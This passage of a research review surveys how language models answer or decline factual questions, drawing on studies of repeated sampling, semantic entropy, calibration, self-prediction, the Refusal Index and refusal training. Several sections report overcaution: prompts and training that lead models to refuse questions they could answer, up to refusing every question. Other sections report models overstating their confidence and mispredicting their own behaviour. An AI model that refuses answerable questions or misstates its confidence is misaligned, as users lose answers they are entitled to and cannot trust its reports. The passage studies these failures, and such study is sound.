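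The categories overlap by design, and "consistently" means only at least half the time. The question about the missing letter meets three of the definitions, because 15 is exactly half of 30. Other patterns fit no category. If a model gave one wrong date 14 times, another wrong date 14 times and a third twice, no answer would reach half, and the "two competing" category requires one of the two answers to be right. The categories covered 96% of the instruction-trained Mistral's errors on TriviaQA, so such gaps are small in practice.

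The researchers also record whether the right answer ever appears among the wrong ones, which depends partly on how many times they ask. A model that gives the right answer with a probability of 5% still has a 21% chance of not giving it in 30 tries. At a probability of 1%, that chance is 74%. So even if the right answer never appears, the model may still give it occasionally.

### Predicting the pattern from one answer

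Asking a question 30 times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers tested whether they could detect the pattern of answers from a single one. They used probes, small classifiers that take as input a model's internal activity as it writes. They used each probe to try to distinguish one category from all the others based on the greedy answer, which a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

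The results are AUC scores. An AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen case from the category above a randomly chosen case from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Category | Lowest AUC of the four models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Consistently correct | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | 0.59 | 0.67 |
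| Two competing | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Many answers | 0.84 | 0.90 |

It is therefore easy to tell from a model's internal states when it would vary its answers to a repeated question, but harder to tell when it would keep giving the same wrong answer. This difficulty may be specific to trivia. Probes identified consistently wrong answers with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90 on a test of what pronouns refer to, and 0.69 to 0.91 on arithmetic problems.

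The researchers also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. They trained it to tell right answers from wrong ones, then kept the answer it scored as most likely to be correct. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions that the instruction-trained Mistral got right under four ways of choosing an answer.

| Pattern over 30 answers | Greedy answer | Random answer | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
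|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 6 | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Mostly correct, with some errors | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Consistently incorrect, right answer appears | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Two competing | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| Many answers, right answer appears | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |
| All questions | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |

On the questions that Mistral usually got wrong in the same way, the probe found the rare right answer 53% of the time, so the model's internal activity can contain information that its most frequent answer doesn't reflect. A single answer can mislead even without random variation, because taking the most likely token at each step doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. The greedy answer was wrong on 12% of the questions that Mistral mostly got right, and right on 11% of those where one wrong answer dominated.

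Overall, the probe beat the most frequent answer by four points, much less than its gains in the middle rows, and it did worse on mostly correct questions. With the raw version of Mistral, it got 62% right, compared with 63% for the greedy answer and 65% for the most frequent one. The detailed results show the probe's large gains on questions where the right answer appeared at least once. The paper's discussion instead places them on questions where many answers appeared and none was right, which is impossible because the probe can only pick from the answers that appeared.

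The probe also learned from thousands of graded examples, and probes trained on one kind of task often failed on others. The researchers present the probe as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors. Probing a model requires access to its internals, while anyone who can use a chatbot could repeat the 30-answer classification on it.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting different answers is difficult because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "June 24, 1896" and "He was born on the 24th of June, 1896". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much the answers varied.

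To measure semantic entropy, researchers sampled ten answers to each question and had another language model group them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is the sum of −p log p over all the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, a split of five, three and two gives 1.03, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on closed models. Another version weights the groups by the model's token probabilities and performs about equally well.

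High entropy signals a likely error. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.790. The average was 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

The method can wrongly flag correct answers when they differ in precision. Llama 2 sometimes said that BSkyB's digital service launched on 1 October 1998 and sometimes only that it launched in 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers into two groups and the model looked unsure, although both answers were right.

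Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it has learned a common misconception. In the invented example above, semantic entropy would flag Model C and give Model A a perfect score.

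### Errors that never vary

Tan and colleagues studied the errors that semantic entropy misses. They call an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Their study covers nine sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. It is the closest follow-up on newer and larger models to the 30-answer classification.

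Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from try to try, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a large model's wrong answers, even though the model makes fewer errors overall.

To compare detection methods fairly, the researchers built test sets with equal numbers of errors of each kind and the same number of right answers. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models and two sets of questions.

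| Detection method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

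Semantic entropy often does worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. This is probably because these errors, by definition, don't vary, while some right answers vary a little, so the method rates the errors as more trustworthy. The average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported covers all errors together, so it doesn't show the weaker performance on self-consistent ones.

The probes' performance drops less, but when they are tested on subjects different from those of their training questions, their AUCs on self-consistent errors fall to between 0.69 and 0.79.

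A second model helps because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The second model processes the first one's answer, and a probe on the second model's internal activity gives another estimate of whether that answer is wrong. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters improved detection slightly. The method should fail where both models have learned the same misconception.

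The number of errors that count as settled depends on the temperature. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, which favours the likelier answers. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives one wrong date 90% of the time and the right date 10% of the time, and that a single token determines which date it gives. At 0.5, the wrong date's share rises to about 99%, and the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is 83%, compared with 21% at a temperature of 1. Some of the self-consistent errors in the study may therefore come from models that would occasionally have given the right answer under the 30-answer test.

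In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA when it refused whenever two of its answers disagreed. Settled errors would have remained after this check, provided the model compared its answers correctly. So at most about a third of its wrong answers were settled, and the rest depended partly on random sampling.

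### Stated confidence and answer frequency

Repeated answers can also show whether a model is well calibrated. Wei and colleagues tested calibration in two ways when they released SimpleQA. In one, they asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, then compared the percentages with the share of answers that were right. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was consistently well below it. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

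Wei and colleagues' other test used the 100 repeated tries mentioned earlier, at a temperature of 1, instead of stated percentages. If a well-calibrated model gives its most frequent answer 60 times, it should be right on about 60% of such questions. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so the answers it gave almost every time were mostly right. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by their text instead of their meaning, which probably separated some answers that differed only in wording. This would lower the measured frequencies and make a model look less overconfident than it was.

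Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on newer models in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They compared three measures of confidence: the percentage a model stated, the spread of its repeated answers, and the hedging words it used when told to hedge if unsure. A small classifier trained on people's ratings converted phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" into numbers. The table gives their SimpleQA results for five models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. A higher AUC means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

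| Model | Stated percentage: error | AUC | Hedging words: error | AUC | Spread of answers: error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.82 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

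Claude Sonnet 4's confidence percentages separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, but its hedging words separated them well. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. A finding that a model "doesn't know what it knows" can therefore depend on how the researchers ask. The AUCs count refusals as answers with zero confidence, which helps a model that declines questions it would get wrong, while the calibration errors exclude refusals.

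The spread of answers was not well calibrated either. Tao and colleagues measured its calibration error for nine models on SimpleQA and found values from 0.22 to 0.60. So the close match between answer frequency and accuracy that Wei and colleagues found for o1-preview is not typical, though the studies measured spread differently.

### Whether a model can describe its own spread

If a single response could describe the spread of a model's answers, users could see how uncertain the model is without asking 30 times. Model B's response would give June 24, 1896 as the probable date, and Model A's would give one date. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such descriptions match the answers a model actually gives.

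The researchers sampled 50 answers to a question, then took one more and hid one of its words. A judge model guessed the hidden word twice, once after reading the model's description of its possible answers and once after reading the 50 samples. If the description contains the same information as the samples, the two sets of guesses should match. The score measures the difference between them, so lower is better. As a check, the researchers compared descriptions that indicated which answer was most likely with plain lists of the same candidates, and the fuller description scored better 74% of the time.

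The next table shows average scores, in thousandths, on questions from SimpleQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Model | One greedy answer | Summary of possible answers | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

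When a model was asked to list its possible answers, the list usually described the spread of answers it gave under repeated questioning less accurately than a single answer did. Having the model reason first often made the description even worse, and models trained specifically to reason did no better. Summaries became reliably more faithful only when the model first saw a batch of its own sampled answers, which requires most of the repeated sampling that a summary is meant to avoid.

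In a closer look at Qwen2.5 72B, Kirchhof and colleagues found that its sampled answers included real alternatives on 46% of questions, which a single greedy answer would not show. On another 36%, the samples all agreed, but the model's summary after reasoning listed several candidates. The summaries therefore agreed with the samples about whether there was more than one answer on at most 64% of questions. A model that always gave a single answer would have agreed on 54%.

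A multiple-answer response is therefore weak evidence that a model would vary if asked again. "Either June 24, 1896 or July 4, 1897" could come from a model that gives June 24 every time. Although the extra candidates misdescribed the model's behavior, they helped users slightly. On Natural Questions, 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning included the true answer, compared with 71.3% of greedy answers.

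More recent models also make mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models to predict what they would do and compared the predictions with repeated samples. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, safety and fairness, not factual recall. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. In another, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that a misleading sentence would not change their answer to a sum, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten tries and Gemini's in all ten. Overall, the models predicted better than a simple rule based on their average behaviour, but their skill was limited.

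Some prompts ask the model to state its confidence in each candidate answer. The prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) lets a model propose up to four answers and requires it to add "None of the above", with confidences that sum to 1. According to the summary of results in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), this approach improved calibration on several sets of questions, especially for smaller models, but worsened it for Qwen3 4B on a set of olympiad problems. These tests compare the stated confidences with the right answers, so they don't show whether a model that assigns 40% to a date would give that date in 40% of its answers if asked repeatedly.

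The same limit applies to a training method from MIT. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B to give three different candidates in one response, each with a confidence. The reward rises with the number of right candidates and falls with the average squared gap between each confidence and the truth. One test used questions with some or all of the supporting text removed, so the model often had to guess. The right answer was among the three candidates 27% of the time, compared with 22% for three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence.

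The model's confidences on those questions were poorly calibrated. Its three numbers tended to add up to 1, which implies that one of the candidates was right, but usually none was. The calibration error for its top candidate was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained to give one answer. An explicit "None of the above" option might help, because the model could assign the remaining probability to it.

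Puri and colleagues also found that ordinary training for single answers can narrow the range of answers a model gives when questioned repeatedly. On medical cases that can have several acceptable diagnoses, 30 answers from a model trained to give one diagnosis contained about four different ones, while ten responses of three candidates each, from the model trained to give lists, contained about eight. Agreement between repeated answers may therefore partly reflect how developers trained the model and not only how much it knows.

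Tao and colleagues trained a model more directly on how much its own answers varied. They sampled ten answers from Qwen3 8B to each of 200 SimpleQA questions and sorted the questions into five levels of uncertainty by how much the answers varied. They then trained Qwen3 on sentences that other models had written to express matching levels of doubt. Afterwards, its wording separated right answers from wrong ones much better on Natural Questions, where the AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On other SimpleQA questions, the AUC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The training sentences also contained the correct answers, including some that the model presumably could not have given on its own, so it was also being trained to state unfamiliar facts.

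Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train three families of open models to predict their own behaviour. The predictions improved, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. But tests across models suggested that the gains did not consistently come from special access to a model's own workings. A model can improve at such predictions by learning how language models usually behave, without getting better at detecting its own uncertainty about a particular date.

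## What changes when instructions or training change

Developers can make a model refuse more often by adding a line to its instructions or changing its training. This helps users only if the model refuses questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether it does. For example, two models could each refuse 40 of 100 questions, and each get 50 right if they had to answer all 100, but differ in how many of the refused questions they would have got wrong.

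| | Model D: would be right | Model D: would be wrong | Model E: would be right | Model E: would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 46 | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Refuses | 4 | 36 | 20 | 20 |

Model D could have correctly answered only 4 of the questions it refused. Model E refuses questions regardless of whether it can answer them, including 20 that it could have answered correctly.

Accuracy given attempted is 77% for Model D and 50% for Model E, but it separates them only because they have the same amount of factual knowledge. A third model that would get 77% of the questions right if it answered them all, but refused some at random, would also score 77%.

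### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* proposes the Refusal Index, which isolates a model's skill at refusing questions it would get wrong. The index is the rank correlation between the model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if both probabilities rank the questions in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

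Measuring these probabilities directly would mean asking every question many times, so the researchers run the benchmark twice instead. In the first pass, the model may return the tag "UNANSWERED". In the second, it gets only the questions it refused and is instructed to always answer. The results of the two passes fill in the four cells of a table like the one above.

The calculation assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for how likely the model is to get it wrong. Both follow a bell curve. The model refuses when the refusal score passes a cut-off and errs when the difficulty score passes another. The observed refusal rate and the error rate under forced answering fix the two cut-offs. The researchers then find the correlation ρ between the scores that makes the four counts most likely, and convert it to

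Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

By this calculation, Model D has an index of about 0.86 and Model E an index of 0. A model with the same totals and an index of 0.5 would refuse about 28 questions it would have got wrong and 12 it would have got right.

The researchers wrote four first-pass prompts with different levels of caution. The mildest tells the model to answer only if confident, and all ten of its worked examples contain answers. The strictest tells the model that it is very cautious and prefers "UNANSWERED" to a possible mistake, and six of its ten examples show that tag.

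In the five models compared across prompts, stricter prompts raised accuracy given attempted, but the share of questions answered correctly fell by an average of 80% of its mean level between the least and most cautious runs. The index's standard deviation across the four prompts averaged only 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for accuracy given attempted, 22% for the F-score and 39% for the refusal rate. Gemma 3 12B's index was less stable, at 23%. So for most of these models, telling them to be careful changed how often they refused but hardly improved their choice of which questions to refuse.

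The table shows the SimpleQA results for all 16 models. The prompts encourage refusals, so the refusal rates are not comparable with those in the standard benchmark.

| Model | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Accuracy given attempted (%) | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 85 | 58 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 93 | 37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5 | 74 | 20 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16 | 50 | 32 | 0.42 |
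| Mistral Large | 19 | 43 | 34 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 84 | 21 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 68 | 12 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 4 | 71 | 14 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 235B | 38 | 36 | 59 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6 | 79 | 31 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 42 | 32 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 6 | 36 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13 | 31 | 19 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | 16 | 6 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5 | 71 | 17 | 0.15 |
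| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8 | 41 | 14 | 0.12 |

Qwen2.5 72B and GLM-4.5-Air are a real version of the invented pair. Both answered 5% of the questions correctly and refused nearly three quarters, but Qwen2.5's index is 0.49 and GLM-4.5-Air's is 0.15. These figures imply that Qwen2.5 would have been right on roughly 4% of the questions it refused and GLM-4.5-Air on roughly 11%.

The company behind a model predicted its index better than its size or accuracy did. Accuracy explained about 24% of the variation in the index between models. Claude models and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse.

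Many models in the middle of the table differ by too little to rank. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1, for example, runs from 0.19 to 0.37. The published interval for Gemma 3 12B, −0.07 to 0.19, doesn't contain its estimate of 0.25, so either the interval or the estimate must be wrong.

As a check, the researchers asked each question 100 times and measured how well the frequency of refusal separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, this measure correlated with the index at 0.85. But when the researchers ranked models under eight combinations of prompts and question sets, the rankings by index agreed only moderately (0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the rankings by F-score agreed at 0.90. Much of the F-score's stability came from accuracy and refusal rates. With those effects removed, agreement fell to 0.39 for the F-score and was 0.49 for the index.

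The index also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to give a stable result, and it works only on models that comply when told to answer. It is meant for refusals caused by missing knowledge, not for policy refusals.

### Announcing a penalty

A model that can estimate its own accuracy should refuse more often as the announced penalty for a wrong answer rises. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with penalties of up to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The researchers used questions from Humanity's Last Exam and two other sets on science and mathematics, and asked the model to state its confidence.

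The models kept answering almost every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, and their stated confidence barely changed. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 nano's decision to answer or refuse matched what its stated confidence implied only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and counted a question as refused whenever the model's stated confidence fell below the threshold. On a scale where refusing every question scores 0, this raised GPT-5 nano's score from −0.69 to almost exactly 0, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Much of GPT-5 nano's gain must have come from refusing nearly everything, because its average confidence was 51% and the threshold was above 90%. All ten models in the comparison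 still scored below 0, so their stated confidence was a better guide than their decisions but was still too high.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that four leading models refused more often as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four would have scored higher by refusing every question.

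*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models how many points they would get for right, wrong and refused answers to multiple-choice questions. The settings ranged from 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one to 1 and −8. Moon reports that leading models refused more as the penalty grew, but not by the amount that would maximise their score. They were better at deciding whether to answer or refuse when they used separate steps to answer the question, estimate their confidence and work out the expected score. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) offered 11 leading models an "I don't know" option with penalties of up to 100 points, and Moon reports that there too the penalty had only a partial effect.

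Models can also refuse more often than the stated rule requires. In an experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o refused 47% of questions when the threshold for answering was only 10%.

*Check The Scoreboard* tested only one penalty on each question, ordinary negative marking, which discourages only guesses worse than chance. Under this rule, refusing should almost never help, because a model's best guess should be at least as good as a random pick. GPT-5 models rarely refused, which fits the rule. Command-R+, an older open model, often refused, which probably lowered its score unless its best guesses were worse than random picks. Models generally refused little on the two easier question sets, and those that also took the hardest set refused more on it, which suggests some sensitivity to difficulty.

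### How the wording affects refusals

In Moon's experiments, a researcher could easily mistake general caution for a response to the penalty. The main tests covered 12 versions of four small open models, saved at three stages of training. Each model answered short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, which is to abstain when the probability of being right is below a given level. In some runs, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

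At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect. The table shows the percentage of questions refused by some of these models and by three larger ones.

| Model | Rule only, 50% threshold | Rule only, 90% | Rule and added line, 50% | Rule and added line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
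| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| Phi-4 14B | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 66 | 79 | 80 |

Without the added line, the small models on average refused slightly less when the threshold was stricter. Some also declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with having a fixed level of confidence in the answer. This happened on up to 40% of a model's questions.

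Other changes of wording affected the refusal rate more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the same rule gave refusal rates of 35% and 10%. Simply telling the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, without a threshold, gave a rate of 55%.

The added line caused many needless refusals. At a threshold of 50%, OLMo 3 7B refused 483 of 500 questions, though it was right on 32% of them when told to guess.

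To test whether poor self-knowledge was the only problem, Moon told models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, but their refusals on ordinary questions barely changed with the threshold (see table). A model may therefore be able to apply a threshold to a probability it is given without applying it to its own uncertainty.

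Moon also had software decide whether to release each model's answers. The software asked the model whether its answer was true, used graded examples to convert the probability of "True" into an estimated chance that the answer was right, and released the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. On average, this system answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 71%, 82% and 89%, respectively. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the system answered too often at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had refused every question.

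### Early training to say "I don't know"

The first methods for teaching models to refuse trained them on examples of refusals. R-Tuning, published in 2024, finds the training questions that a model answers unreliably, replaces their answers with "I don't know" and trains the model on the result.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared R-Tuning with ordinary training and newer methods on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the percentages of correct, refused and wrong responses on Natural Questions. "Before training" means that the researchers told the model to refuse when uncertain but did not train it further.

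| Training | Llama: correct | Refused | Wrong | Qwen: correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Examples with answers only | 40.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 30.1 | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 9.3 | 87.4 | 3.3 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Fixed reward for three outcomes | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
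| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

R-Tuning cut Llama's wrong answers by two thirds, but it also cut correct answers by more than a third. The loss of correct answers was much larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions not used in the training. Llama's correct answers there fell from 81.7% to 10.3% because it refused 87.8% of the questions, including most of those it had answered correctly before.

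### Rewarding refusals

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model gives several responses to the same question, a grader scores each one, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

If only correct answers earn a reward, refusals and wrong answers score the same, so the model learns nothing from a group of responses that contains only those two. When the group also contains a correct answer, training makes refusals less likely. This explains why refusals disappear in the fourth row of the table.

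In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained the same two models and tested them on four sets of questions. These are the average percentages without retrieved documents, with refusals calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | Correct: before, after | Refused: before, after | Wrong: before, after |
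|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1, 31.0 | 14.8, 48.5 | 53.1, 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.7, 18.6 | 15.9, 68.5 | 61.4, 12.9 |

Llama lost about one right answer for every 30 wrong ones it avoided, and Qwen about one for every 12. Qwen lost far more in Gao and colleagues' rerun of this method (the fifth row of their table), which halved its right answers. The rerun used different training questions, so the number of right answers lost depends on more than the reward.

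They also found that this fixed reward can lead to what they call an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, and in these groups the refusals score best. In one setting, Llama soon refused every question. All responses in a group then earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing more.

KARL avoids this problem by making the reward for a refusal depend on the group of responses. A refusal loses a point if any response in the group is right and gains one if none is. In the first stage of training, only correct answers are rewarded on half of the questions. Llama's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%, while its right answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%.

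However, the same model got more questions right, 56.3%, when it was trained only to be correct. Compared with that version, KARL gave about 14 fewer right answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Many users would accept that trade, but it means that about a third of KARL's refusals may be on questions that Llama could have learned to answer.

The size of the reward for refusing controls how cautious the model becomes. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama with three different rewards and tested it with retrieved documents. Each reward implies a confidence threshold above which answering earns more on average than refusing.

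| Reward for refusing | Implied threshold | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

Unlike the thresholds stated in prompts, these rewards moved refusals steadily in the expected direction. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 1.1 right ones. The next step removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones. If nothing else changed, about 63% of the answers lost in that step were right, as expected from a model whose threshold had moved from 50% to 75%.

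Other experiments confirm that the loss of correct answers from more frequent refusals varies. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), training rewarded a refusal as much as a correct answer. Qwen3 8B, which had rarely refused, then refused 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its correct answers therefore fell from about 22 per 100 questions to 18, and its wrong answers from nearly 78 to 27.

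*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a worse trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones. After training that rewarded refusals, Qwen3 4B's wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it refused 41% of the questions, so at most 49% of its responses were correct. If it had refused almost nothing before training, it lost nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. With the same reward, the smaller Granite 3.3 2B refused every question. On open questions, the training didn't reduce wrong answers, because the models initially said "I don't know" too rarely for it to be reinforced.

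### Training for a changing threshold

A model trained with one fixed reward learns one level of caution. Moon tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow any confidence threshold given in the prompt, using examples at 50% and 90%. At a new threshold of 30%, the model should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered fewer, 17% compared with 31%. After training on four thresholds, it answered more questions at lower thresholds: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

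But what the model had learned depended on the exact prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions the model answered rose from 75% to 93%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training for a requested threshold. Reinforcement learning on Qwen3 14B produced no consistent gains. The second method used a separate copy of the model, trained to judge whether an answer was right, and released only answers that passed the threshold.

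On TriviaQA, the trained judge released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own judgement released answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Per 100 questions, right answers therefore rose from about 16 to 26, while wrong answers stayed between 4 and 5. The judge must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because more caution could not have produced this result. The skill transferred only partly to questions from another set, where the judge beat the original filter but scored below refusing everything.

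### Reasoning

Developers commonly train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this kind of reward eliminated refusals, and most of them became wrong answers. Qwen2.5 refused 32.5% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset before the training and none afterwards. Per 100 questions, it gave 14 more right answers and 18.5 more wrong ones.

Moon found a related effect in preference training, which teaches models to give the responses that people or other models prefer. In all four families of small models, the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew, by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

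Thinking before answering doesn't necessarily reduce refusals. In the Refusal Index study, Qwen3 32B refused 68% of the questions without thinking and 71% with it, and its Refusal Index was the same in both modes. Thinking can also change which answers are right. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, asked Qwen3 8B the same TriviaQA questions in both modes. Thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.7% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7.5%. They counted refusals as incorrect, so some of these changes may involve refusals.

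### Lists of candidates

Training that penalizes wrong answers could also encourage a model to list several candidate answers without choosing one. *TruthRL* and *KARL* can't show whether this happens, because both report only correct, refused and wrong responses. If the grader counts lists as refusals, a list gets a reward of 0 in *TruthRL*, the same as "I don't know", and a rise in lists would look like a rise in refusals.

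The prompt experiments are no more informative on this point. With either the "UNANSWERED" tag or Moon's added line, a model that follows the instructions must give a single answer or refuse, so it cannot offer two candidates.

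## What measurements inside models show about declining and guessing

Instructions and training change how often a model refuses, but its responses don't show why it refuses one question and guesses at the next. To find out, researchers examine the activity inside the model. Most of them use small open models, because outsiders can't examine the internal activity of the leading commercial ones.

### Finding a feature and testing it

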